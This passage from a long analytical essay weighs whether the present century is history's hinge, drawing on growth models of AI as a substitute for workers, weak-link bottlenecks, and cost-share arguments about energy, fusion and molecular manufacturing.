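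MacAskill correctly objects that this method is sensitive to the starting date. Applied to centuries, Laplace's rule gives about 1% if the count begins with civilisation and 0.05% if it begins with *Homo sapiens*. But Ord has a good reason for preferring a prior that falls over time. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one, whereas being unusually funny or strong in one century does not prevent the same in the next.

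MacAskill considers fast growth the strongest argument against his view. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of exceptional growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in the present 10,000 years or so, because growth like today's cannot last longer than that. Spreading that 10% evenly over a hundred centuries gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same figure that Karnofsky reached by a different argument. MacAskill objects that the argument doesn't single out the present century from the others in that period.

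He also argues from past trends. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, accepted slavery and had no idea how long humanity might last, so that person would have done better to pass resources on to people today. Knowledge is still growing, so the same reasoning suggests that people today should pass resources on to later generations.

Andreas Mogensen (2022) criticizes both arguments in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill. He points out that MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential people out of an astronomical number, which already assumes a vast future. Parfit's idea was that our survival is in doubt. If we knew that the hinge claim was true in MacAskill's sense, we would already know that humanity would survive for a very long time, and nobody would need to hurry to prevent extinction.

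Without that built-in assumption, the prior is much higher. Mogensen's argument depends on averaging a person's chances across the possible population sizes. Suppose that a population is equally likely to number 10 or 1,000. Each member's chance of being the most influential is half of 1 in 10 plus half of 1 in 1,000, which is about 1 in 20. Using the average population size of 505 would wrongly give 1 in 505. In symbols, the prior is E(1/*N*) and not 1/E(*N*), where *N* is the size of the population and E means the expected value. Small populations contribute most of the prior even when large ones are just as likely. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, the probability of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

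Mogensen is right about this, but the correction supports Parfit's view more than Karnofsky's. All of the increase comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. The correction makes a short and dangerous future a good reason to take the hinge seriously, whatever the danger turns out to be. It does not support the most ambitious version of Karnofsky's thesis, which is that humanity will found a civilisation this century that lasts billions of years.

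Mogensen objects to the argument from past trends because MacAskill never clearly distinguishes spending from investing. For example, using one's time to recruit more altruists counts as investing, while permanently changing a society's values seems to count as spending. The trend also gives no reason to save if investing has become more effective at the same pace as spending. This is a serious problem for MacAskill's advice about money, but it matters less for the question of when history's main turning point will come.

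Karnofsky objects more generally to reasoning from low priors, because some people will presumably live in the most important century, and a rule that reliably led them to believe otherwise would be dangerous. That is true, but any cautious rule fails in rare cases, and a looser one would raise false alarms in many ordinary centuries. The objection is a good reason to look at the detailed evidence, though it doesn't show what the prior should be.

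### Transformative AI is a different claim

Transformative AI could arrive by 2100 without this being the most important century, so the dispute about the hinge doesn't imply that predicting such AI requires evidence millions of times stronger than anyone has. AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did and be followed in later centuries by several more changes just as large. This century might not be especially influential in MacAskill's sense either, if nobody at the time understood enough to steer events. If AI automated scientific research, it might bring the later changes forward into this century, making it more likely to be the most important, but that is an additional prediction.

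Karnofsky gives a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100. If it comes, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he gives at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 17%, near the bottom of his 15–30% range.

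The prior probabilities are also very far apart. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy report on "semi-informative priors", which bases its forecast only on how long people have been trying to build AI, how much effort they have put in and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. Its best guess for artificial general intelligence, which would include the research-automating AI he has in mind, is 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Going from 20% to two-thirds takes a likelihood ratio of 8, while he needs a ratio of 180 or more for the claim that this is the most important century.

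The required ratio of 8 is modest, and the 20% comes from the short history of AI research, not from the growth record. Because that history is short, the coming decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever made in the field. A comparable figure for biotechnology or fusion power would require its own starting date and measure of effort.

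## What a new acceleration needs: a way to multiply labour

Growth theory may connect the unusual era to AI in particular. On one prominent account, growth sped up for thousands of years because larger economies supported more people, and it levelled off when extra output stopped leading to extra people. If that account is right, another great acceleration would need a new way of turning output into workers.

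### How growth sped up and levelled off

A firm can double its output by building a second, identical factory and hiring a second, equally skilled workforce. It doesn't have to invent its product again, because both factories can use the same design. The economist Paul Romer made this property of ideas central to growth theory in 1990. Since doubling workers and machines is enough to double output, improving the technology as well more than doubles it, as in Roodman's worked example. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

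Increasing returns make growth speed up only if extra output leads to more of the inputs. Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people can spend part of what they produce on new machines. While food was scarce, labour was accumulable too, because a bigger harvest kept more children alive. More people also meant more ideas, which raised output again, and this ideas feedback loop made growth faster with each cycle.

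In 1993, Michael Kremer looked for evidence of the loop by comparing five regions that had no contact with one another from about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Their order by population at the start exactly matches their order by technology in 1500. A match like this would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But the sample is only five regions, and Davidson notes that Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain its lead without any effect from population.

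The demographic transition to smaller families broke this loop in the richest countries from about 1880. Extra output still bought machines and research but no longer led to extra people. Growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising for other reasons. But ideas also became harder to find, and the two trends roughly cancelled out, so income per person grew at about 2% a year. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately sustained this rate. If so, growth should slow as population growth does.

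Davidson thinks the demographic transition explains why growth levelled off better than a shortage of good ideas does. In several growth models, growth keeps accelerating despite the measured difficulty of finding ideas if population responds to output, and it levels off even with a much milder difficulty if population doesn't respond. These results come from models, and he admits that the evidence for choosing between growth models is poor. But his account explains both the long acceleration and its end, which the fitted curves could not.

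### The condition for acceleration

Erdil and Besiroglu give a precise version of the argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They use two equations:

Y = A·K^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

Y is output, K is the combined stock of accumulable inputs, and I is investment in research. A is productivity, or how much the economy gets out of a given quantity of inputs. Each exponent describes what happens when something doubles:

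- β: if K doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^β.
- λ: if research investment doubles, productivity grows 2^λ times as fast.
- φ: if productivity doubles, its growth rate falls by a factor of 2^φ, because the easier ideas are gone.

Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

The ratio λ/φ is the percentage by which productivity eventually rises for each 1% rise in research investment. Suppose an economy doubles both K and its research investment. Doubling K multiplies output by 2^β, and the better technology that results from the research eventually multiplies it by a further 2^(λ/φ). If the two exponents add up to more than 1, output more than doubles, and the next doubling of inputs takes less time than the last. If they add up to less than 1, each doubling takes longer, unless something outside the loop, such as population growth, makes up the difference.

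The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/φ at about 0.32 for the United States, which is a pessimistic view of research. If λ is 1, φ must be about 3.1, so each time productivity doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes more than eight times as much research investment. Even so, accumulable inputs need returns of only 0.68 to pass the test.

Capital alone doesn't reach that figure. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard exponent of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour, close to their shares of income. Capital's share has risen lately, to 42% of US private business income in 2023 (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*), but the total is still well below 1.

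| What extra output can buy | β | λ/φ + β | Output after doubling K and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.30 | 0.62 | 1.5 times |
| Machines, using capital's 2023 share | 0.42 | 0.74 | 1.7 times |
| Machines and a full substitute for workers | 1.00 | 1.32 | 2.5 times |

Whether growth can accelerate depends almost entirely on having a manufactured substitute for workers. With one, growth could accelerate even if land and other inputs that nobody can multiply accounted for up to about a third of the returns (a margin of 0.32).

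Such a substitute could make growth very fast even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy where technology is fixed and people can invest in both machines and AI workers. Its growth exceeds 30% a year if one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They put the cost at about $15,000, using the computer prices of the time and a middling estimate of the brain's computing power. A savings rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country, would then be enough. If the brain does ten times as much computing, the cost rises to $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produced. Computers have kept getting cheaper, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

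### A machine that copies people

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* illustrates the argument with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that copies people. The copy is an adult with the original's skills and memories, so nobody has to spend years raising it. Copies cost something to make, but there is no limit on their number.

In Karnofsky's numerical example, 100 people produce 100 units of output a year. Making one more copy of a person takes 10 units, and 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5%. The next year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units. That output is used to make more copies, who have more ideas. Growth is unremarkable for a while, and then the numbers become too large for the spreadsheet to display. When Karnofsky instead let the population grow at a constant rate, the spreadsheet ran for about a thousand simulated years without this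 problem.

The Duplicator involves no AI, but it restores the feedback loop because more output can once again produce more workers. Karnofsky thinks that advanced AI or "digital people" could do the same. In a footnote, Davidson adds brain emulation, artificial wombs, genetic engineering and even everyone choosing to have as many children as possible. All of these would make labour accumulable, though the growth rates would differ enormously because children take two decades to become workers and a computer program takes moments to copy.

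Growth theory therefore narrows the requirement from "something radical" to "something that multiplies effective labour", meaning the total work done by people and by anything that can replace them. This rules out many technologies without singling one out. A forecaster who accepts this requirement should consider an explosion in growth much more likely to come from AI or another source of workers than from, say, a better battery.

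The narrowing applies only to explosions, because a lasting halt to growth or a collapse needs no new workers. The condition could also be met if ideas became easier to find. With capital's exponent at 0.3, λ/φ would have to exceed 0.7, a little over twice Bloom's estimate. Nothing in the recent record suggests that this is happening in the economy as a whole. But Davidson reports that returns to research are far better in computer hardware than in the wider economy, and he accepts that progress may be slow in one period and fast in the next.

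The theory also doesn't predict whether anyone will build a substitute for workers, so Davidson takes his dates from elsewhere. He cites a survey in which AI researchers gave full automation by 2080 a probability of about 30% or 60%, depending on how the question was asked; a colleague's estimate of about 70% for human-level AI by the same year; and his own earlier estimate of about 15%.

### Why electricity and computers did not do it

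If inventions can restart the acceleration, we might have expected some of the great ones of the last 150 years to do so. The electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived while American income per person grew at about 2% a year. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist asks what a forecaster in 1970 would have predicted if told how cheap computing would become. Many would surely have said that growth would take off.

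Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this history is a good reason to start with a low probability that any given invention will make growth explode. They expect fusion power, for example, to be valuable without having that effect. Their case for treating AI as an exception rests on labour, the most important input to production and one that people cannot increase by reinvesting output. Electricity and computers were additional kinds of capital. By the arithmetic above, an economy that accumulates only capital reaches 0.62, or at most 0.74, so the theory would predict steady growth.

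This is a fair answer, but it understates how much past inventions resembled AI. Computers replaced clerks who did sums by hand, and combine harvesters replaced people who threshed grain. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, the sector's productivity growth since then would have been at least 87% lower. Machines have therefore been replacing workers on a huge scale for decades, and this produced growth of 2% a year.

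Their estimates are shaky. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". They calculate that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same kind of work. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that gap almost vanishes. The paper's broad picture is still plausible, and it suggests that replacing workers at most tasks may not be enough for a new acceleration.

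Jones reads the same history more gloomily. Perhaps growth would have slowed without electricity and computers, because ideas were getting harder to find, and each great invention only kept it at 2%. AI might be the next such invention. Older data show few signs of anything more dramatic. Davidson describes seven tests by the economist William Nordhaus for signs that information technology was pushing the American economy towards explosive growth. Five found none, and the other two suggested a date around 2100. But the data ended in 2014, before most of the progress that makes people think AI could replace workers.

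### Tasks that still need people

Davidson uses the example of a cheese sandwich to explain why a century of automation never sped up growth. Making the sandwich has three stages: making the bread, making the cheese and putting them together. If machines do the first two instantly and a person does the third, sandwiches are made only as fast as that person can assemble them. Similarly, farming became vastly more productive, but people wanted only so much food, so its share of the economy shrank and other kinds of work limited growth instead.

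Economists measure the problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited amounts of one task can raise output without limit. Below 1, the scarce tasks put a ceiling on it. Jones and Tonetti call these scarce tasks "weak links" and set σ at 0.3. If AI did some tasks perfectly and at no cost while everything else stayed the same, output would be multiplied by

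(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the cost share of those tasks, meaning the fraction of total spending that currently goes on them. Software's share is about 2%, so free and unlimited software would add less than 1% to output. Work that people do with their minds accounts for perhaps a third of the economy. Making all of it free and unlimited would add less than a fifth. At a σ of 0.5 it would add half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple output.

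Erdil and Besiroglu also put σ below 1 but get much bigger numbers, partly because they let the workers and machines freed by automation move to the remaining tasks. If σ is 0.3 and AI can do unlimited amounts of 95% of tasks, output rises about 3.6-fold by Jones and Tonetti's formula. If everything freed from that 95% could move to the last 5% and be equally useful there, output would rise about 72-fold. The true figure is presumably between the two, because workers may be less useful in their new jobs, as when an accountant retrains as a nurse.

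Both results allow a burst of explosive growth. A 3.6-fold rise amounts to about five years of growth at 30%, and a 72-fold rise to about sixteen. Whether growth reaches 30% depends on how quickly the automation happens, since the same gain spread over a century would raise annual growth far less. Davidson similarly argues that if people always want human carers, spending on care will eventually take up most of the economy and slow its growth, but everything else could grow explosively until then.

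The other reason for the disagreement is the size of σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily American firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti explain that this differs from substitution between tasks, because firms also respond to prices by moving tasks from workers to machines. That makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are, so the published range is probably too high for substitution between tasks, but this argument doesn't establish a value as low as 0.3.

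Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with automation speeding up research and research speeding up automation. If machines keep improving at their past pace across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes 13% for 2040 from the fast scenario and considers even that too slow. It expects at least 30% by then, with automation coming sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to their views on weak links.

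Both simulations assume, rather than predict, how fast AI will take over tasks. The two rates come from the past of two parts of the economy, and the results follow largely from that choice. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and other colleagues have since built a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), human work survives even with unlimited computing power if machines can never do some essential physical task at any price. Jones and Tonetti suggest tasks that might remain beyond machines for at least the next few decades, such as rewiring an old building or comforting a patient with dementia at night.

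AI research has its own bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI systems that need less computing power as the equivalent of population growth, because the same computers can then run more automated researchers. In this model, more capable systems alone cannot keep progress accelerating, because the number of automated researchers stays fixed without gains in efficiency.

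The bottlenecks make the requirement stricter. A new source of labour has to be able to do nearly everything that people do, or very quickly take over the tasks it can do. The imaginary Duplicator would meet this standard immediately, since a copy of a nurse can do whatever the nurse can. AI has to meet it task by task, and it needs good robots for the physical tasks. The theory therefore fits the Duplicator better than it fits AI, which is what people usually apply it to.

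Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth at more than one-third if AI becomes able to replace people in any job. Erdil and Besiroglu think it is about as likely as not if AI automates nearly everything. Allowing for the chance that no such AI comes in time, Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%, and in an appendix at about 30%. The economists in the main survey he found were far more doubtful. All of them were at least 90% sure that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey gave them growth figures only from 1900 onwards and no information about AI or the longer acceleration.

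### Other explanations of the unusual era

Many economists don't accept that population drove the acceleration. Davidson acknowledges that most papers on very long-run growth describe a single transition around the Industrial Revolution, as Garfinkel does. In one of them, by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, growth is slow while production depends on a fixed amount of land, and rises once technology improves enough for firms to use less land. Others attribute much of the acceleration to coal. On these accounts, the natural forecast is that growth will continue at about its current rate, though a second transition remains possible.

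Douglass North, and later Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, attributed the era's growth mainly to institutions. People invest and invent more when the law protects their property and rulers cannot take the proceeds at will. If that is what made the era unusual, poor countries can still grow quickly by improving their institutions, while the richest have less to gain and could slow down if theirs decay. The number of workers would then matter less than the rules they work under. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that anyone who finds this persuasive should be less confident that a larger workforce would cause explosive growth.

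The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), instead emphasises a change in beliefs. Between 1500 and 1700, educated Europeans came to think that systematic study of nature could improve everyday life, and they built networks for sharing and testing what they learned. On this view, growth should last as long as those habits do, and the next acceleration would come from a better way of finding things out. AI that was good at science would qualify, and new instruments or a better way of organising research might too.

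In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon argued that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% at first, by 1% after fifty years and by two-thirds of 1% after a hundred. The unusual era of growth would then fade without any crisis, unless a new technology raised the yearly gain. American incomes have long grown by 2% a year, which seems to contradict this, but incomes also depend on capital and education, and Philippon's claim is only about productivity.

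These rival explanations do less to weaken the claim that cheap substitutes for workers would speed up growth. The calculation with AI workers at $15,000 each does not depend on why the Industrial Revolution happened. It assumes only that doubling both workers and machines about doubles output. The rival explanations do weaken the converse, that only a new source of labour could set off another acceleration. The growth record favours AI over other possible causes of an acceleration only to the extent that this converse is true.

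## Energy, nanotechnology and the argument from cost shares

Hanson used past growth modes to estimate how fast the economy would grow in its next era, but they didn't show what would cause that growth. To find a cause, he looked at the national accounts and asked which part of today's economy is big enough that improving it would transform the rest. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he answered that it was human labour. If he is right, fusion power and machines that build things atom by atom could do everything their supporters hope for without starting a new era of growth, which would rule out two of the main alternatives to AI.

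### Why a breakthrough in one industry is not enough

Hanson starts from diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, and a spectacular improvement in one of them makes the tractor only slightly better. He thinks the same is true of industries. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each account for only a small percentage of economic activity, so a breakthrough in one of them could not make the whole economy grow 60 to 250 times as fast, the jump he expects based on past transitions. He rejects even "radical nanotechnology" as a cause of such a jump, because he thinks it would only reduce the cost of capital for manufacturing, which he puts at less than 10% of American GDP. Wages, by contrast, make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, and he argues that much of the remaining third pays indirectly for labour done earlier.

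Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without causing explosive growth, so Hanson has to explain why they might do so in future. He pictures tasks as a landscape, with those people do best on high ground and a rising sea covering those that machines do better. So far the sea has covered a little land at a time, and each newly automated task has made the remaining human work more valuable. But machines with nearly human abilities might reach a wide plateau, where a small further improvement would let them take over a huge number of jobs at once. Growth would then speed up because factories can make machine workers much faster than parents and teachers can raise human ones. Computers also get cheaper faster than the economy grows, and a faster-growing economy would improve them faster still.

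Hanson had been more doubtful ten years earlier. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued that growth depends on the return from the worst project investors still find worth funding. Investors race to be first to each better project, and the race uses up the extra profit. A technology that improves a moderate number of projects might therefore leave growth unchanged. Hanson thought that nearly free electricity generation would have only a minor effect in the short term, because someone would still have to deliver the power and the economy would have to reorganise to use it. He doubted that any single technology could quickly improve almost every kind of investment. Labour is the obvious exception, since almost every project needs it.

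### What the shares are now

Americans spent nearly $1.6 trillion on energy in 2023, or 5.7% of GDP, compared with a long-term average of 7.0%, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *Alaska residents spent three times more on energy than Florida residents* (2025). State shares ranged from 1.4% in the District of Columbia to 13.2% in Alaska (EIA, *State Energy Data System 2023*). Worldwide, consumers spent nearly $10 trillion on energy in 2022 (International Energy Agency, *Strategies for Affordable and Fair Clean Energy Transitions*, 2024). That was about a tenth of world output, in a year of unusually high prices. Manufacturing is roughly a tenth of the American economy and about 15% of the world's.

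Labour's share has fallen since Hanson wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0% of American nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The United Nations' *Reduced inequalities* gives a world figure of 52.6% of GDP in 2025. Two thirds is now too high, but labour still costs the American economy about nine times as much as energy does.

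### Hulten's theorem

Economists have a more exact version of Hanson's reasoning. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that when one industry becomes slightly more productive, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the same percentage multiplied by that industry's sales as a fraction of GDP. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write it as

d log TFP = Σ λᵢ · d log Aᵢ

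Here Aᵢ is the productivity of industry i, and λᵢ is that industry's sales divided by GDP. TFP (total factor productivity) is the productivity of the whole economy.

Suppose that energy sales equal 6% of GDP, and that energy companies learn to supply 1% more with the same workers and equipment. Output rises by 0.06%, because the companies could instead supply the old amount with 1% fewer resources, freeing resources worth 0.06% of GDP to produce something else. This result doesn't depend on how many industries use energy or what they use it for, because in a well-functioning market the price already reflects what a little more energy is worth to its buyers.

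The same rule applies to an increase in the supply of labour or capital, weighted by its share of income. For a large change, the calculation also relies on the assumption that an input's share stays the same however far its price falls. If it does, an A-fold gain in productivity multiplies output by A^λ. The last column of the table shows the gain needed to raise output about 14-fold, equivalent to ten years of growth at 30%.

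| Input | Share | Output after a tenfold gain | Gain needed for 14 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 6% | 1.15 times | 10^19-fold |
| Manufacturing | 10% | 1.26 times | 250 billion-fold |
| Labour, at its present US share | 53% | 3.4 times | 140-fold |
| Labour, at nearly Hanson's share | 65% | 4.5 times | 57-fold |

A tenfold improvement in energy produces a one-time 15% increase in output. The world economy already grows by that much every four and a half years at its present rate. Even if the whole gain came within a decade, it would add less than one and a half percentage points to annual growth.

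### Why a blackout is worse than the share suggests

This calculation may miss how much the rest of the economy depends on electricity. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, quote a speech in which the economist Larry Summers imagined the country losing 80% of its electricity. He joked that some economists would point out that electricity is only 4% of the economy, so the loss could not be more than about 3%. In fact, he said, "there wasn't really going to be much economy." Baqaee and Farhi make the same point by comparing electricity with Walmart. Each has sales of about 4% of American GDP, but Walmart would be easier to replace because shoppers could go to another store.

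Elliott and Jackson attribute much of the difference to time. In their example, computer chips are a $500 billion market, and chipmakers suddenly become 5% less productive. In the long run, chips cost about 5% more and the economy loses about $25 billion, as Hulten's theorem predicts. In the short run, nobody can replace the missing chips at any price, so manufacturers cannot finish 5% of the goods that need them. All the goods that contain chips are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion, ten times as much. The 2011 earthquake in Japan had a similar effect. According to research Elliott and Jackson cite, direct damage to the disaster area reduced national growth by less than 0.1 percentage points, but broken supply chains raised the total to nearly 0.5.

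The theorem also assumes an efficient economy. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models firms that borrow at a cost. In that model, even a small shock to an industry with a small share can have a large effect on welfare.

These are serious objections to using cost shares to measure importance, but they give little support to the claim that cheap energy would transform growth. A car can't run without its chip, but more chips alone don't produce more cars. When an input is hard to replace, a shortage lowers output by more than its cost share suggests, and an abundance raises output by less. Baqaee and Farhi show this in a simulation of the American economy. Oil and gas has about the same sales as retail trade, but a large productivity loss in oil and gas does far more harm than the same loss in retail, while a productivity gain does less good than it would in retail.

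They also measured the effect of the oil shocks of the 1970s. Crude oil's share of world GDP rose from 1.8% in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, while production fell 13% below its trend. Using the share from before the crisis, the estimated loss was 1.8% of 13%, or 0.23% of world output. Correcting for the rise by using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, gives a loss of 0.61%, which is nearly three times as large but still modest. By 1986 oil's share had returned to its 1972 level.

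### How much free energy would add

The size of the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between energy and other inputs. If the workers and machines that used to produce energy can move to other jobs, an A-fold productivity gain in an input with share s multiplies output by

(s·A^(σ−1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))

This formula is for a simple economy in Baqaee and Farhi's paper, in which industries do not buy from one another. When σ is exactly 1, it becomes the A^s of the previous table. For energy, with s at 6%, it gives:

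| σ | Energy ten times as productive | A thousand times | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | +5.7% | +6.4% | +6.4% |
| 0.5 | +8.7% | +13% | +13% |
| 1 | +15% | +51% | no limit |
| 2 | +54% | 61 times the output | no limit |

In the top row, nobody can use extra energy in place of anything else, so free energy saves the 6% of resources that used to go into producing it. The rest of the economy can absorb those resources and grow from 94 to 100, a gain of 6.4%. In the bottom row, energy can replace most other inputs, so its old cost share no longer limits the gain.

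Most of the evidence points to the upper rows. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes more expensive takes up a larger share of spending, because people cannot cut back enough to offset the higher price. This happened with oil in the 1970s and again between 2021 and 2022, when American energy spending rose from 5.6% to 6.7% of GDP, by EIA figures. Conversely, when an industry becomes very productive, its share usually shrinks. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that if industries had kept their 1948 shares, American productivity would have risen by 87% by 2014. It rose by 68%, because spending moved towards the industries that improved slowly.

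However, how people respond to price changes over a few years is a poor guide to how they would respond over fifty. People who pay more for petrol this year keep the same car, but over decades they can replace cars and furnaces and rebuild whole cities. An elasticity measured in an oil crisis also can't reflect the effects of machines that nobody has invented yet. This is the main weakness of the case against energy, and coal is the best example of it.

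### Coal and the Industrial Revolution

The historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), described every economy before the eighteenth century as "organic". Plants supplied people's food, the fodder for working animals, most of the fuel and many of the raw materials, so the sunlight that crops and trees could capture in a year limited production. More woodland for fuel meant less land for wheat. Coal removed this limit, because miners could dig up energy that plants had stored over millions of years. By 1850, England and Wales would have needed more woodland than their entire land area to get as much energy from firewood as they got from coal.

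If Wrigley is right, a new source of energy was essential to the largest acceleration on record. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), also put coal near the centre of his explanation for why England industrialised before the most advanced parts of China. A forecaster could reasonably ask why a new source of energy should not lead to another acceleration.

Hanson's argument is about cost shares, and energy's share of the economy is far smaller today, at about 6%, than it was in 1700. Most people in an organic economy lived near subsistence and spent most of their income on food. That food was also fuel, since human and animal muscle did most of the mechanical work. Energy in this broad sense was therefore a very large part of the economy, and by the cost-share argument, an improvement in energy would have mattered most.

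Besides making heat cheaper, coal could also replace people and horses, because steam engines turned its heat into motion for pumping, spinning and hauling. Robert Allen argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that Britain's high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent such machines there. Early steam engines used so much fuel that they were hardly worth running anywhere except at a coal mine. On Allen's account, coal mattered largely because it could replace labour, which is close to Hanson's view of what the next jump requires.

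Other economic historians think coal mattered much less. In *Coal and the Industrial Revolution* (2007), Gregory Clark and David Jacks found that coal output grew mainly because demand grew, and that better mining technology contributed little. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam power added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. But Crafts used growth accounting, which weights each technology by its share of costs or income, so his result cannot show whether such shares are a good measure of importance.

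His dates show a risk in using present shares for long forecasts. An economist in 1760 would have found coal mining and cotton spinning to be tiny industries and might have dismissed both. That would have been a good forecast of their effect on total output for the next few decades, but not for the following century, when steam spread to railways, ships and factories.

### Abundant energy in 2026

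The best modern case for energy therefore depends on uses that hardly exist at today's prices. With cheap enough power, people could desalinate seawater for farming, make liquid fuel from air and water, grow food indoors, or extract metals from ordinary rock. In each case energy would replace something scarce, such as fresh water, farmland or rich ore. J. Storrs Hall, in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2021), argues that Americans gave up much of this future in the 1970s, when their energy use per person stopped growing after a long rise. He blames much of the disappointing progress since then on hostility to nuclear power.

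Productivity growth did slow at about that time, which gives Hall's argument some support. But American energy use per person has fallen since the 1970s, while output per person has more than doubled. If energy were the main limit on growth, half a century without any increase in energy use per person should have slowed growth far more.

Even on generous assumptions, abundant energy would fall well short of starting a new era of growth. Suppose it made land, water and raw materials, as well as energy itself, ten times as productive, and that these inputs together account for 20% of costs. If cost shares stayed constant, output would rise by 58%. That would be a great benefit, particularly to countries short of water or fuel, but it equals only about fifteen years of growth at the present world rate. People would also still have to build and run the desalination plants and indoor farms.

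Solar power is the energy technology closest to testing these predictions. The price of solar panels has fallen by more than 99% since the mid-1970s, and the sunlight reaching the earth carries several thousand times as much energy as people use. In 2025 solar contributed more than any other source to growth in the world's energy supply, providing more than a quarter of the increase (IEA, *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*). It was the first modern renewable source to do so. About $365 billion a year now goes into solar projects (Down To Earth, 2026), out of the $3.4 trillion in total energy investment that the IEA expects for 2026 (*World Energy Investment 2026*).

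None of this has visibly sped up the world economy so far. That is only weak evidence against Hall, because solar supplied very little energy until recently and panels are only part of the cost of reliable power. The rest goes on land, installation, batteries and transmission lines, and much of it is labour. Electricity also meets only about a fifth of the world's final energy demand, so cheap solar power makes no difference to a furnace or ship that burns fuel until someone replaces it with an electric one.

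Fusion is much less advanced, and no fusion plant yet sells electricity. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a capsule of hydrogen fuel and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. This was the first controlled fusion reaction to release more energy than the light delivered, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. In 2024 the organization building ITER, an international reactor in France, announced that research operations would begin in 2034, nine years later than planned. Private companies have promised to move faster. Helion signed a contract in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems has announced a plant in Virginia for the early 2030s.

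Working fusion plants would not necessarily make energy cheap, either. Their fuel would cost very little, but fuel for today's nuclear plants also costs fairly little, and their power is still expensive because the plants cost so much to build. A fusion plant needs powerful magnets or lasers, and materials that can survive years of bombardment by neutrons. To reduce the price of energy tenfold, engineers would have to make such plants work and then make them very cheap to build.

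### Machines that place molecules

Molecular manufacturing is a more ambitious proposal, because it would make nearly all manufactured goods cheaper. Physical objects differ mostly in how their atoms are arranged, and K. Eric Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that machines could one day arrange atoms directly. In ordinary chemistry, molecules move at random and react where they meet. In Drexler's scheme, a tiny mechanical arm would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece, so that a bond formed only there. Other machines would join the resulting parts into larger blocks, and the blocks into finished products.

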